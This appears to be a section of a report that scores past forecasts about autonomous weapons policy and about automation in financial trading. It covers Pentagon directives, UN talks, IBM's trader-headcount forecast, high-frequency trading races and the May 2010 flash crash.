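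The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and left its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). In one small change, a supervised weapon protecting an uncrewed vehicle no longer needed the senior review if it fired only at equipment, the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense. Congress has since tightened the rules slightly by requiring the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws.

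On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, to ask how he would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or weakened human judgement.

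The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted the Pentagon to adopt the technology faster and keep the safeguards. Its draft defence bill, finished on June 10, urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also put the review process into law, and require ways for people to stop a weapon and records of how the weapon selected its targets. The Arms Control Association notes that the bill would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

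### The Geneva talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. Diplomats first discussed autonomous weapons there in May 2014, set up a formal group of experts that first met in 2017, and agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement.

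António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on binding rules to start by the end of 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting them that November. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). On November 21 member countries agreed to develop rules within two years but left open whether they would be binding.

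ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained of a "watered-down mandate". It is a small step forward, since the earlier experts' mandate was mostly to discuss. But after more than twelve years, no treaty limits these weapons specifically.

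Anderson and Waxman were right about the outcome and largely right about who would support a ban. It is less clear that their argument about definitions was right. There is still plenty of confusion about definitions, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that even the Pentagon's terms need updating. But the main obstacle in November 2026 was that some of the countries building the weapons did not want to be bound, and a perfect definition would not have changed that. The countries in favour could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997, but it would bind only those who joined.

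### Whether there is an arms race

In an arms race, countries buy weapons in response to their rivals, and since 2015 rival countries have bought autonomous weapons for this reason. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, which it said was meant to overcome China's advantage in numbers. Replicator missed the two-year target, but the Pentagon later requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for fiscal 2026. Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's drones throughout their war.

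On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the US military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), at the same level as the headquarters that run operations in Europe or the Pacific. An internal memo of November 30 set October 1, 2027, as the date for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate some existing powers if Congress did not act. The start date is a target, so it is not scored here.

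The command's approved mission, to supply "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", is less radical than its name suggests. A person steers most such machines today, so the command is good evidence of a race to build drones but weaker evidence of a race to let them choose targets.

The open letter's forecast applied only if a major power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons. Several did, so the forecast can be scored like any other. The letter and the two lawyers gave no dates, so the table uses December 2026 as the date for their forecasts.

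| Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter: a global arms race if a major power pushes ahead | The United States, China, Russia and others were competing to build AI-guided weapons | Correct |
| Open letter: autonomous weapons become cheap and ubiquitous | Guidance computers were cheap, but few weapons searched for their own targets | Partly right |
| Open letter: they spread to terrorists, warlords and dictators | Armed groups had many drones, but people steered them or set their routes in nearly all known cases | Partly right |
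| Anderson and Waxman: autonomy arrives by small steps | Engineers added it one function at a time | Correct |
| Anderson and Waxman: jamming leads engineers to cut the radio link | This drove adoption in Ukraine | Correct |
| Anderson and Waxman: a treaty ban gains little traction | There was no treaty, and major military powers opposed binding rules | Correct |
| Anderson and Waxman: norms grow gradually | The US had a policy and more than fifty countries had endorsed a declaration, but nothing bound them | Partly right |
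| Arkin: robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers | Nobody had tested this in combat | Too vague to score |

The third verdict is the most generous. The best example of an armed group with an autonomous weapon is Yemen's Houthis, who reportedly use an Iranian missile that circles until its sensors detect an aircraft. There is no good evidence that terrorists have had weapons that search for people.

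The main evidence for the verdict on norms is a declaration about responsible military use of AI that the United States launched in February 2023. It extended ideas from Pentagon policy to other governments, much as Anderson and Waxman had recommended. But Russia and China did not endorse it, and the 2026 memorandum shows how easily a president can reopen rules that are not set by treaty.

The campaigners' and the lawyers' forecasts can both score well because they were compatible. The campaigners forecast what would happen without a ban, not that governments would agree to one. Anderson and Waxman also expected an arms race, though they thought it would mostly be a race to find defences. The two sides disagreed about whether a ban could have stopped the race, but nobody tried one, so the record doesn't show who was right.

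### Whether the campaign slowed deployment

These weapons may still be uncommon because of the campaign against them, in which case their slow spread should not count against the open letter. Officials may have avoided projects that would attract protests, and such decisions leave little evidence.

The Pentagon's directive is the most obvious candidate for a policy that warnings helped bring about. It came two days after Human Rights Watch's report, too soon for the report to have prompted it, but earlier warnings by people like Noel Sharkey may have influenced it. Drafts or minutes from 2011 and 2012 could show whether they did.

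Records of the senior reviews would be better evidence. If officials rejected or delayed several weapons and cited public opposition, the campaign probably had an effect. But the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Even complete records would leave out any project whose managers kept a person in charge to avoid the review.

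Researchers could also compare weapons that campaigners opposed with ones they mostly left alone, such as missile defences. If autonomy slowed after 2012 only in the first group, that would suggest that campaigning had an effect, but would not prove it, because a missile over the sea is also much easier to identify than a fighter in a town.

The clearest known effects are on companies. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. The Pentagon continued the project with other firms. In February 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful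 purpose. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

In both cases the Pentagon could turn to another supplier, so the refusals probably caused delay and expense more than lasting restraint. Ukraine adopted automatic guidance quickly once jamming made it useful, while the campaign was at its most active, which is also evidence against a large effect. None of this evidence meets the standard needed to excuse a warning, so the verdicts do not change.

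### The missing evidence on Arkin's claim

No field data appear to test Arkin's claim. A fair test would compare civilian deaths per attack between machines and soldiers choosing targets in similar places and against similar enemies. It would also have to count the attacks each correctly refused to make. No army is known to have published such figures, or to have sent a weapon with anything like Arkin's governor into combat. The hit rates of drones in Ukraine measure how well the drones steer, which has little to do with whether they chose a lawful target.

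Historical cases do not settle the question either, because people interpret them differently. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Anderson and Waxman cited this as a case of people trusting a computer that was wrong, while Arkin cited it as a case of human error. The Navy's investigation supports Arkin. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew, who were expecting an attack, believed it was descending towards them.

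That shows a machine can be right when frightened people are wrong, but the computer had only measured an aircraft's height, and Arkin's claim is about much harder judgements. He also set no date and did not say which soldiers a robot had to outperform, or by what measure, so the claim would be too vague to score even if armies published their data.

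## The forecast that nine in ten traders would be gone by 2015

Armies publish almost nothing that could test Arkin's claim about robots, but research firms count banks' staff every year. We can therefore check one of the best-known forecasts about automation in finance, that nine out of ten traders in the City of London, Britain's main financial district, would be out of a job by 2015. The forecast began as a narrower claim by IBM, which people broadened as they repeated it.

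### From a survey to a headline

The nine-in-ten figure comes from *The trader is dead, long live the trader!*, which IBM's consulting arm published in March 2006. IBM and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, gathered the views of 402 business leaders from 296 financial firms in 61 countries. IBM reported that the average respondent intended to cut their firm's traders "from forty to four across most product groups", meaning the types of things a firm trades, such as shares or government bonds.

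The sentence comes from a passage about agency trading, in which a bank buys or sells for a client, charges a commission and takes almost no risk. IBM expected commissions to shrink because clients could increasingly see prices and place orders themselves. Banks would have to earn more from principal trading, where they risk their own money. The respondents also expected to organise their firms around industries instead of products, so some traders who left a product group might only have moved to another team.

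IBM was therefore reporting a plan rather than making a forecast. The sentence had no date, though the study as a whole looked ahead to 2015. Later in 2006, IBM's *Tackling latency*, a paper about reducing the delay before trading systems respond, turned the plan into a forecast that only four of every 40 traders then active in a product group would be "left standing by 2015".

In the trade press, the WatersTechnology article *IBM* went further and reported that nine out of ten City traders would be out of a job in 2015, mainly because of algorithmic trading, in which a program decides the timing, price or size of orders. Neither IBM paper made a separate forecast for the City. The same article reported that analysts and officials at securities firms already doubted the numbers.

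IBM had a commercial reason to make the change sound large. *Tackling latency* promoted IBM equipment for processing market data, which a bank would be more likely to buy if it expected its rivals to replace nearly all their traders. But the paper itself was less sweeping than the headline. It described star traders as "safe for now", said many trades would still need human judgement, and noted that people had been predicting the death of the trader for at least 20 years.

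The version scored here is the one in *Tackling latency*, because it is IBM's own statement and has both an amount and a date.

### What happened to the headcounts

Coalition, a research firm, counts the staff who bring in revenue at twelve of the world's largest investment banks. The table combines the 2011 figures published by IBTimes UK (2016) with a later series from Coalition (2020).

| Date | Bonds, currencies and commodities | Equities (shares) | These two together | All front-office staff |
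|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 27,100 | 21,400 | 48,500 | 69,100 |
| Early 2014 | 20,600 | 19,100 | 39,700 | 57,700 |
| Early 2016 | 18,300 | 18,800 | 37,100 | 54,800 |
| Early 2020 | 16,200 | 15,800 | 32,000 | 49,000 |
| Mid-2024 | – | – | about 33,600 | about 51,000 |

The last column also includes people who advise on mergers and help companies sell shares and bonds. The figures for mid-2024 are estimates. *In The News*, from Coalition Greenwich (formerly Coalition), put the total at 51,000 in mid-2025, in line with a year earlier. S&P Global (2024) put the number of advisory and underwriting staff at 17,400 in June 2024, leaving about 33,600 for the rest. The small rise since 2020 may not mean much, because Wells Fargo has replaced Credit Suisse among the twelve banks.

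A fair test of IBM's forecast would start in 2006, but there seems to be no comparable count for that year. The earliest count is for 2010, when the twelve banks had 66,800 front-office staff, according to Bloomberg's *Global bank headcount shrinks for eight years running* (2018). The gap matters because it includes the 2008 financial crisis. Still, the number of people in the two trading businesses cannot have fallen by 90% between 2006 and early 2016, because the banks would have needed 371,000 of them in 2006, more than five times their entire front office in 2010.

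The harder problem is that these figures include salespeople, who deal with clients, and researchers, who analyse companies and markets. Traders could in principle have almost disappeared while everybody else stayed. Suppose that traders made up a share *w* of the two businesses in 2011, that 90% of them had gone by early 2016, and that nobody else lost a job. The total would then have fallen by:

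0.9 × *w*

The number of staff actually fell by 23.5%, so *w* would have to be about 26%. IBM's forecast could therefore fit the figures since 2011 only if traders were no more than about a quarter of the staff and nearly all the lost jobs were traders' jobs.

It is very unlikely that nine in ten traders were gone by 2015. In the mid-2010s, most trades in American corporate bonds still took place by phone or message, and banks needed traders to handle them. Coalition recorded a sharp fall in equities staff in the year to early 2020, but it found cuts across all functions, not just trading.

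IBM's forecast was partly right. Headcount in these businesses fell substantially, but by far less than 90%, even in the latest counts. The bank figures may exaggerate the decline in trading jobs, because some of the work moved to specialist trading firms such as Jane Street and Citadel Securities, which are not in the sample.

### How much of the fall was automation

Automation was only one reason banks cut staff. After the 2008 crisis, regulators made banks hold more capital against the bonds and other assets on their books, which made trading less profitable. American law also restricted banks from trading for their own profit, which IBM had expected to replace lost commissions. McGeever (2017), in *More fixed income business but 7 percent fewer traders at big banks*, listed tighter regulation, cost-cutting and automated trading as reasons for the fall in bond, currency and commodity staff.

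Between 2012 and 2016, the seven European banks in Coalition's sample cut these staff by 30%, from 11,650 to 8,119, while the five American banks cut theirs by 16%. The two groups traded in many of the same markets and could buy much the same software, so automation doesn't explain the difference well. If the European banks had also cut 16%, they would have lost about 1,700 fewer people, which is nearly a third of all the cuts at the twelve banks. Those extra cuts probably had more to do with Europe's debt crisis and with banks leaving whole markets than with automation.

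The comparison between shares and bonds also suggests that automation alone did not cause the job losses. From 2011 to 2016, staff in bonds, currencies and commodities fell by 32%, while equities staff fell by only 12%, even though share trading was much more automated than bond trading. Part of the difference may be that equities desks had already replaced many of their traders before 2011.

Automation's effect is easier to see when business is good. Coalition Greenwich found that the twelve banks' trading revenue rose by 14.5% in 2025, to $174.7 billion, while their front-office headcount was flat at mid-year. Volatile markets explain much of the extra revenue, but the banks could handle the business without many more people. Coalition Greenwich's *In the news* (2026) reports that trading volume in American corporate bonds has risen by more than 40% since 2022, while the number of people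 on dealers' trading desks has kept falling. Kevin McPartland, the firm's head of market structure research, said volume could not have grown that fast without automation.

### Goldman Sachs's two remaining traders

One desk did lose almost all its traders. In 2000, 600 people at Goldman Sachs's New York headquarters bought and sold American shares for the bank's large clients. By early 2017 there were two, MIT Technology Review reported. Trading programs did the rest of the work, supported by 200 computer engineers.

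This was a fall of 99.7%, larger than IBM had forecast. But the total number of people, including engineers, fell by 66%, from 600 to 202. Marty Chavez, a Goldman executive, said the bank had found that one engineer could replace four currency traders. At that ratio, replacing all the traders would cut the total number of jobs by three-quarters.

Goldman's desk could lose nearly all its traders while the twelve banks lost less than a quarter of their staff in five years, mainly because the desk was a small part of a large business. If each of the twelve banks had employed 600 such traders in 2011 and lost 598 of them by 2016, about 7,200 people would have gone, or 15% of the 48,500 in the two trading businesses. That estimate is too high, because Goldman's desk had 600 traders at its peak in 2000, and some of them had probably left before IBM made its forecast.

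The rest of an equities business was harder to automate, including designing complicated contracts based on share prices, lending to hedge funds, and finding buyers for blocks of shares so large that selling them on the open market would push the price down. In 2017, electronic trades brought in only about 45% of the revenue from ordinary share trading, according to MIT Technology Review. Clients would often pay a person to handle the other trades.

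Goldman's desk also did the kind of work IBM described as agency trading. If IBM had limited its forecast to traders who carry out clients' orders in large American companies' shares, it might have been nearly right, perhaps a few years early. Its mistake was to apply the number to "most product groups".

### Foresight's softer forecast

In 2011, five years after IBM's forecast, the British government's Foresight project published *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets*. In a chapter on technology, Dave Cliff, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, wrote that it was "reasonable to speculate" that the number of human traders "could fall dramatically over the next ten years". He thought it possible but unlikely that some market roles would no longer need people, and he expected the number of people in the markets to "remain significant" for the next decade or so.

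The claim about a dramatic fall is too vague to score. Reuters' *Shrunken headcount* shows that sales, trading and research staff at the twelve banks fell by 34% between 2011 and early 2020, and that their front-line workforce later stayed about the same size through the pandemic. Readers would disagree about whether that fall was dramatic. The forecast is also hedged with "could", so it would not have been wrong even if no trader had lost a job.

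In the same chapter, Cliff forecast more firmly that the number of front-line traders at major financial institutions was "likely to fall". This was correct, as far as the combined headcounts can show. It was a safer forecast than IBM's, because banks were already cutting staff in 2011. He added that demand might grow for people who develop trading algorithms, which fits Goldman's 200 engineers.

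His main argument was that people are too slow to compete with computers. This was a good reason to expect software to replace people in carrying out orders, where a fraction of a second can change the price. The argument applies much less to jobs that involve persuading a client or deciding how much risk to take.

Research that Cliff reviewed had already suggested that speed was not the only thing that mattered. In 2001, IBM researchers showed that two trading programs could beat human traders in a laboratory market. Marco De Luca, Cliff and colleagues ran new experiments for Foresight in which, as in real markets, orders arrived gradually instead of all at once. The programs' advantage over people became much smaller. De Luca and his colleagues concluded that the earlier results probably owed a lot to the artificial set-up, and perhaps to how fast computers react.

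### Why bonds were slower than shares

IBM also overestimated how quickly automation would spread from shares to other markets. Most of the executives it surveyed saw a threat to commissions only in shares. IBM called this "striking" and told them that electronic trading would have a similar impact on every kind of product, but the executives' view was more accurate for the period up to 2015.

| Market | Electronic share of trading |
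|---|---|
| US shares, orders from institutions | 69% in 2005 |
| US government bonds (Treasuries) | 55% in 2025 |
| US investment-grade corporate bonds | 8% in 2013, about half by early 2026 |
| US municipal bonds | 18.7% in 2025 |

The figure for shares comes from the research firm TABB Group, which IBM cited in *Tackling latency*, and the others come from Coalition Greenwich. The two firms measured slightly different things, since TABB counted how investors sent their orders to brokers. But the gap is large enough to suggest that corporate bond trading in 2026 was still less electronic than share trading had been 20 years earlier.

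In electronic trading, a person may still choose the price and click a button, so it is not the same as algorithmic trading. But electronic trading usually has to come first, since a program can't easily trade in a market where people agree prices by phone.

Share trading was easier to automate because shares are standardised and trade often. A large company usually has one main type of share, and an exchange continuously shows what buyers and sellers are offering for it. A program can see the current price, split a large order into small pieces and sell them over a day. Foresight's researchers explained this in terms of *liquidity*, which is how easily people can buy or sell something without moving its price much. The more liquid a market is, the more often it makes sense to trade there, and the more useful an algorithm becomes.

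The same company may have dozens of bonds, each with its own interest rate and repayment date, and some of them go for days or weeks without a trade. If a pension fund wants to sell $5 million of such a bond, a dealer usually has to:

1. estimate a price from similar bonds, because there may be no recent one;
2. decide whether to buy the bond with the bank's own money;
3. find another investor who wants it, or hold it and risk a fall in its price.

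All three steps involve judgement, and a program that gets the price wrong could leave the bank with a bond nobody else wants. Municipal bonds, which American states and cities issue, are an extreme case. There are about a million different ones, compared with a few thousand companies listed on the main US stock exchanges, so it makes sense that they come last in the table.

Automation has nevertheless spread steadily through corporate bonds. The electronic share of US investment-grade trading, which covers bonds from safer companies, rose from 26% in 2019 to 40% in 2022, according to Coalition Greenwich. On an electronic platform, an investor can ask several dealers for a price at once, and a dealer's program can answer small, routine requests by itself. Investors can also ask for one price for a whole basket of bonds, so a mistake in pricing any single bond matters less. This method, known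 as portfolio trading, accounted for 11.4% of US corporate bond trading in January 2026.

Trading does not always become more electronic. The electronic share of trading in Treasuries, which are among the most liquid bonds in the world, fell by four percentage points in 2025. Coalition Greenwich attributed the fall to more voice-negotiated trades that packaged Treasuries with other contracts. Electronic trading of Treasuries still grew by 8%, to $570 billion a day, but total trading grew faster.

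### Which traders kept their jobs

IBM was more accurate about which traders would remain than about how many. It expected the remaining traders to be stars who took risks and understood their clients, and demand for such traders was strong in 2026. Headhunters and executives expected banks to hire more senior traders and pay them more after the banks' best year for markets revenue since 2009, according to Oman Observer's *Banks plan trader hiring spree with uplift in business* (2026).

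Some junior jobs have survived too. In spring 2026, Coalition Greenwich interviewed 34 people in electronic share trading at American brokers and banks for its *U.S. equity electronic trading* (2026). About half expected to employ more people to cover the desk, and 48% expected to add trading assistants. Around 40% planned to hire more quantitative researchers and specialists who analyse how well trades are carried out. But many desk heads expected AI to take over much of assistants' repetitive work, and junior staff worried that this would close the usual route into the job.

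Brokers still gave AI fairly narrow tasks. Coalition Greenwich (2026) reported that about a third used it to adjust trading algorithms as the market moved. Only 6% used it to choose a trading strategy, though another 35% expected to do so soon.

In November 2026, traders still thought AI agents able to do their whole job were "a long way off" (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts*). They pointed to the value of personal relationships and the danger of an agent going rogue. Traders have an interest in believing this, just as IBM had an interest in forecasting the opposite. The analysts and securities firms' officials who doubted IBM's forecast in 2006 were right, but AI systems in 2026 can hold a conversation with a client, which the programs of 2006 could not do.

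## Forecasts of faster markets and machine-made crashes

IBM forecast how many people would still work in the markets. Other forecasters predicted what share of trading would be done by computer programs, how fast those programs would become, and whether they would cause a disaster.

### Why an order book rewards speed

Most share trading goes through an *order book*, the list of offers to buy and sell that an exchange's computer keeps for each share. The computer ranks offers by price and then by arrival time, so the earliest of several offers at the same price trades first.

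Suppose a share is worth £10.01 and three traders have each offered to buy 500 shares at £10.00. Nine times out of ten, the next seller sells 500 and the value stays at £10.01. One time in ten, a seller with bad news sells 1,500 and the value drops to £9.97.

| Place in the queue | Small sale | Large sale | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gains £5 | Loses £15 | 0.9 × £5 − 0.1 × £15 = £3.00 gain |
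| Second | Does not trade | Loses £15 | 0.1 × £15 = £1.50 loss |
| Third | Does not trade | Loses £15 | 0.1 × £15 = £1.50 loss |

The three orders are identical, but only the first is worth placing. The traders further back buy only when a lot of people want to sell, which is usually a bad time to buy.

Speed also lets a trader profit from out-of-date prices. If good news raises a share's value to £10.06, anyone still offering to sell at £10.02 stands to lose 4p a share. The seller's program tries to cancel the offer while other programs try to accept it. The exchange processes their messages one at a time, so a message that arrives a millionth of a second late fails.

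Distance matters for the same reason. In *Technology trends in the financial markets*, a review for the Foresight project, Cliff, Brown and Treleaven (2011) calculated that light takes about 18 milliseconds to travel between London and New York. A London trader reacting to a New York price is therefore at least 36 milliseconds behind. In that time, an ordinary desktop computer in New York can carry out about 110 million instructions. Trading firms respond by renting space for their computers in or beside the exchange's data centre, a practice called co-location.

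### How much of the trading programs would do

Algorithmic trading can be slow. Cliff and his colleagues gave the example of a fund that wants to sell a million shares between noon and 3 p.m. without pushing the price down. If past trading suggests that 3 million shares will change hands in the first hour, 4 million in the second and 6 million in the third, the fund's program sells about 230,000, then 310,000, then 460,000. A high-frequency program might buy some shares, hold them for three seconds and sell them for a tiny profit, thousands of times a day.

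In 2006 the research firm Aite Group estimated that algorithms handled about a third of US share trades and expected them to handle half by 2010. Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, estimated in *The race to zero* (2011) that high-frequency trading alone had grown from less than a fifth of US turnover in 2005 to between two-thirds and three-quarters in 2011. Foresight's final report gave a lower figure a year later, possibly over 60%. Even that is well above half, and high-frequency trading is only part of algorithmic trading, so Aite's forecast was correct and probably too cautious.

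The same method does not work for London. Goldman Sachs expected algorithms to handle 60% of deals there within a year, up from roughly 40% in 2006. Foresight put high-frequency trading at about 30% of UK share trading in 2012, but the share for all algorithmic trading could have been almost anything above that. No good evidence shows that algorithms reached 60% in 2007, though they almost certainly did later, so the forecast is rated "late". This is one of the least certain verdicts in the sample, since a reliable count for 2007 could change it to "correct".

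Cliff and his colleagues relayed a third forecast, which they credited to the US market regulator and the Boston Consulting Group, that high-frequency trading would exceed 70% of share trading in both the United States and Europe by 2015. That date was too early. In 2015 the share was around half in the United States and lower in Europe. The American share had stopped growing around the time of the forecast, partly because so many fast firms were competing for the same small profits.

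### Five years for the technology, ten for everything else

Cliff, Brown and Treleaven also forecast which technologies trading firms would use by 2020 or 2022. They looked for existing products that few traders used yet. They argued that the important trading technologies of 2011 had all existed in 2001, so a careful observer could have predicted their rise.

They thought their picture of the future was "readily achievable within five years or so" if politics and economics did not get in the way, but they assumed that both would and allowed up to ten years. One obstacle was that even very profitable firms judged new technology by its effect on the next three months' accounts. Another was that few people could program the specialised chips. Office politics also got in the way. They wrote that a manager could have replaced many traders with software at any time in the previous five years,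 but the remaining traders would have seen it as a declaration of war.

This is much better reasoning than that of the Pentagon's planners in 2005, who plotted the speed of computer chips and used it as a proxy for everything else. The ten-year figure was still fairly arbitrary, because the argument includes no reason why politics should double the wait rather than triple it.

| Forecast for 2020 to 2022 | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
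|---|---|---|
| Firms rent cloud computers to design and test strategies | Banks and funds did this routinely by 2022 | Correct |
| Custom chips replace ordinary servers beside exchanges | The fastest firms ran their trading on such chips by 2022 | Correct |
| Software-defined silicon in wide use for this | Firms used other kinds of chip | Wrong |
| Computers design the trading algorithms | Computers tuned many algorithms, but people still chose most strategies | Partly right |
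| Lower barriers to entry | Software and computing power became easier to buy, but a few firms dominated the fastest trading | Partly right |
| London's leading position under serious threat by 2020 | London lost some share trading but stayed a leading centre | Too vague to score |

Cliff and his colleagues expected firms to do the heavy calculation in distant cloud data centres and then send the finished algorithm to a machine beside the exchange. They did not expect high-speed trading itself to move to the cloud, because the delay would be too long.

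Their forecast for that machine was half right. They expected firms to replace general-purpose computers with chips that have the algorithm built into their circuits and so don't have to fetch and read instructions. Deutsche Bank said in 2011 that one such chip, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), had cut its delay from about 80 microseconds to a few. FPGAs are hard to program, so the three forecasters thought firms would move on to software-defined silicon, chips that programmers could adapt with something close to an ordinary programming language.

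The main maker of software-defined silicon was XMOS, founded by David May, a colleague of Cliff's at the University of Bristol. Its chips ended up mostly in audio equipment and voice-controlled devices, while trading firms hired specialists to program FPGAs. The forecasters correctly saw what traders wanted, but they were too specific in predicting which product would supply it.

### Algorithms that computers design

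Cliff had invented one of the trading programs that beat people in IBM's 2001 experiments. It has a small number of settings, which work like knobs that turn from 0 to 1, and the best positions depend on the state of the market. A computer can search for them with a *genetic algorithm*:

1. It creates many copies of the program with random settings.
2. It runs every copy in a simulated market and keeps the ones that make the most money.
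3. It combines the settings of the survivors, adds small random changes and starts again.

A person would struggle to adjust hundreds of settings this way, but a computer can do it overnight. Cliff and his colleagues therefore expected firms to hire programmers to write systems that would design the algorithms, rather than to write the algorithms themselves.

Firms now use machine learning to find patterns and adjust their programs, so the forecast was right about the direction of change. But in 2026, four years after the forecast's end date, brokers still gave AI fairly narrow tasks, few let it choose a trading strategy, and people made most of the larger choices.

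### What the forecasters thought ten years later

In spring 2023 the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics brought many of the Foresight contributors back together to compare what they had expected with what happened. Kevin Houstoun, who had served on the project's lead expert group, said the project had largely been right about computers, the cloud and artificial intelligence, but had missed digital currencies and the growth of software sold as a service.

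The panel was lenient because the contributors were assessing their own work. Houstoun also runs a company that sells trading software to banks, a business the project had said would grow. His company's success is still evidence for that part of the forecast, and the two misses he named were large.

Alistair Milne of Loughborough University was less positive, saying the technology was giving "greater market power to a few major players" because it cost so much to set up. Cliff, Brown and Treleaven had expected nearly the opposite, reasoning that if anyone could rent computing power and buy ready-made components, small firms could copy what investment banks did. That was true of ordinary algorithmic trading, but in a race where only the fastest firm gets paid, a cheaper, slower system is worth very little.

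The forecast about London was based on the idea that trading computers can be located anywhere. The three forecasters imagined a "Country C" that built data centres, trained graduates and set low taxes, and strongly hinted that it might be China. They wrote only that this "could" threaten London, so the forecast can't be proved wrong. Amsterdam overtook London in share trading in January 2021, but the cause was Brexit, which moved trading in EU companies' shares into the EU. In 2025 London still handled more than a third of the world's currency trading, more than any other centre.

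### The race to zero

In 2011 the London Stock Exchange claimed the world's fastest system, which took 126 microseconds to receive a message and reply, according to Computerwoche's *Algo trading network speed limit needed*. That July Haldane put the lower limit for executing a trade at around 10 microseconds. He said the next step in what traders called the "race to zero" was nanoseconds, and that technologists were already dreaming of picoseconds, or trillionths of a second.

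The forecast about nanoseconds was correct. At the 2023 conference Spyros Skouras, an economist who had contributed to Foresight, said that market time was now measured in nanoseconds. In a 2024 benchmark test, a specialised chip reacted to a price in about 14 nanoseconds. A complete trade still takes longer, because the message has to reach the exchange and the exchange has to process it. Haldane only reported a hope of reaching picoseconds, so that is not scored as a forecast.

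Firms also found ways to send prices faster between cities. In 2011 the fastest link between New York and Chicago was a new fibre-optic cable, and the company that laid it had dug through mountains to get the shortest path. But light moves about a third more slowly in glass than in air, so microwave towers were soon sending prices faster than the cable. Gbenga Ibikunle of the University of Edinburgh told the Systemic Risk Centre's conference about a disused army mast in a Belgian village, on the straight line between London and Frankfurt. Several trading firms tried to buy the mast at auction.

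For years it was unclear how much trading was a race between traders, because ordinary exchange data record only the winners. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this by obtaining every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange concerning the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. The messages include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so the researchers could see who had lost.

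They found about 537 races a day in the shares of each of the hundred largest companies, or roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had arrived slightly later, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put it first.

These races made up about 22% of trading volume. The average prize was about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated that such races were worth around $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, costing investors roughly £5 for every £100,000 traded. Six firms won 82% of the races, which supports Milne's point about market power.

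The cost is small compared with what computers have saved investors. Oliver Linton of the University of Cambridge reminded the 2023 conference that trading had become cheaper for both small and large investors. But the savings came mostly from replacing slow manual trading, and it is hard to see how an investor gains when a firm reacts in five microseconds instead of ten. Skouras concluded that making the whole market faster no longer improves it, but that each firm gains a great deal from being faster than other traders, which explains why firms kept competing on speed.

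For the Foresight project, Skouras and Doyne Farmer had proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short time and then match them all at once, so that traders would gain nothing by arriving a microsecond earlier. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that removing the races in this way would cut the cost of trading, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by about 17%. Most large exchanges still match orders continuously.

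### The crash of May 6, 2010

American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. The official investigation, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* summarises, blamed a single large sale for starting the fall and high-frequency trading for making it worse. The crash went roughly as follows:

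1. Prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m. the fund manager Waddell & Reed began to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.
2. The firm had told its program to sell 9% of whatever volume had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.
3. High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so Waddell & Reed's program sold faster.
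4. At 2:45 p.m. the futures exchange's system stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then began to rise.
5. Meanwhile many firms' programs had stopped trading shares because the prices looked wrong. In some shares, the only offers left were placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use.
6. By about 3 p.m. most prices had recovered, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

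Step 3 matters most. If 10,000 contracts trade in a minute, a program set to 9% sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though no more people want to buy than before. The program used volume as a sign of demand, which it usually is.

Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from roughly $30 to one cent in seven seconds, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Haldane noted that shares in the auction house Sotheby's rose from $34 to $99,999.99 at the same moment. Both extreme prices came from placeholder offers.

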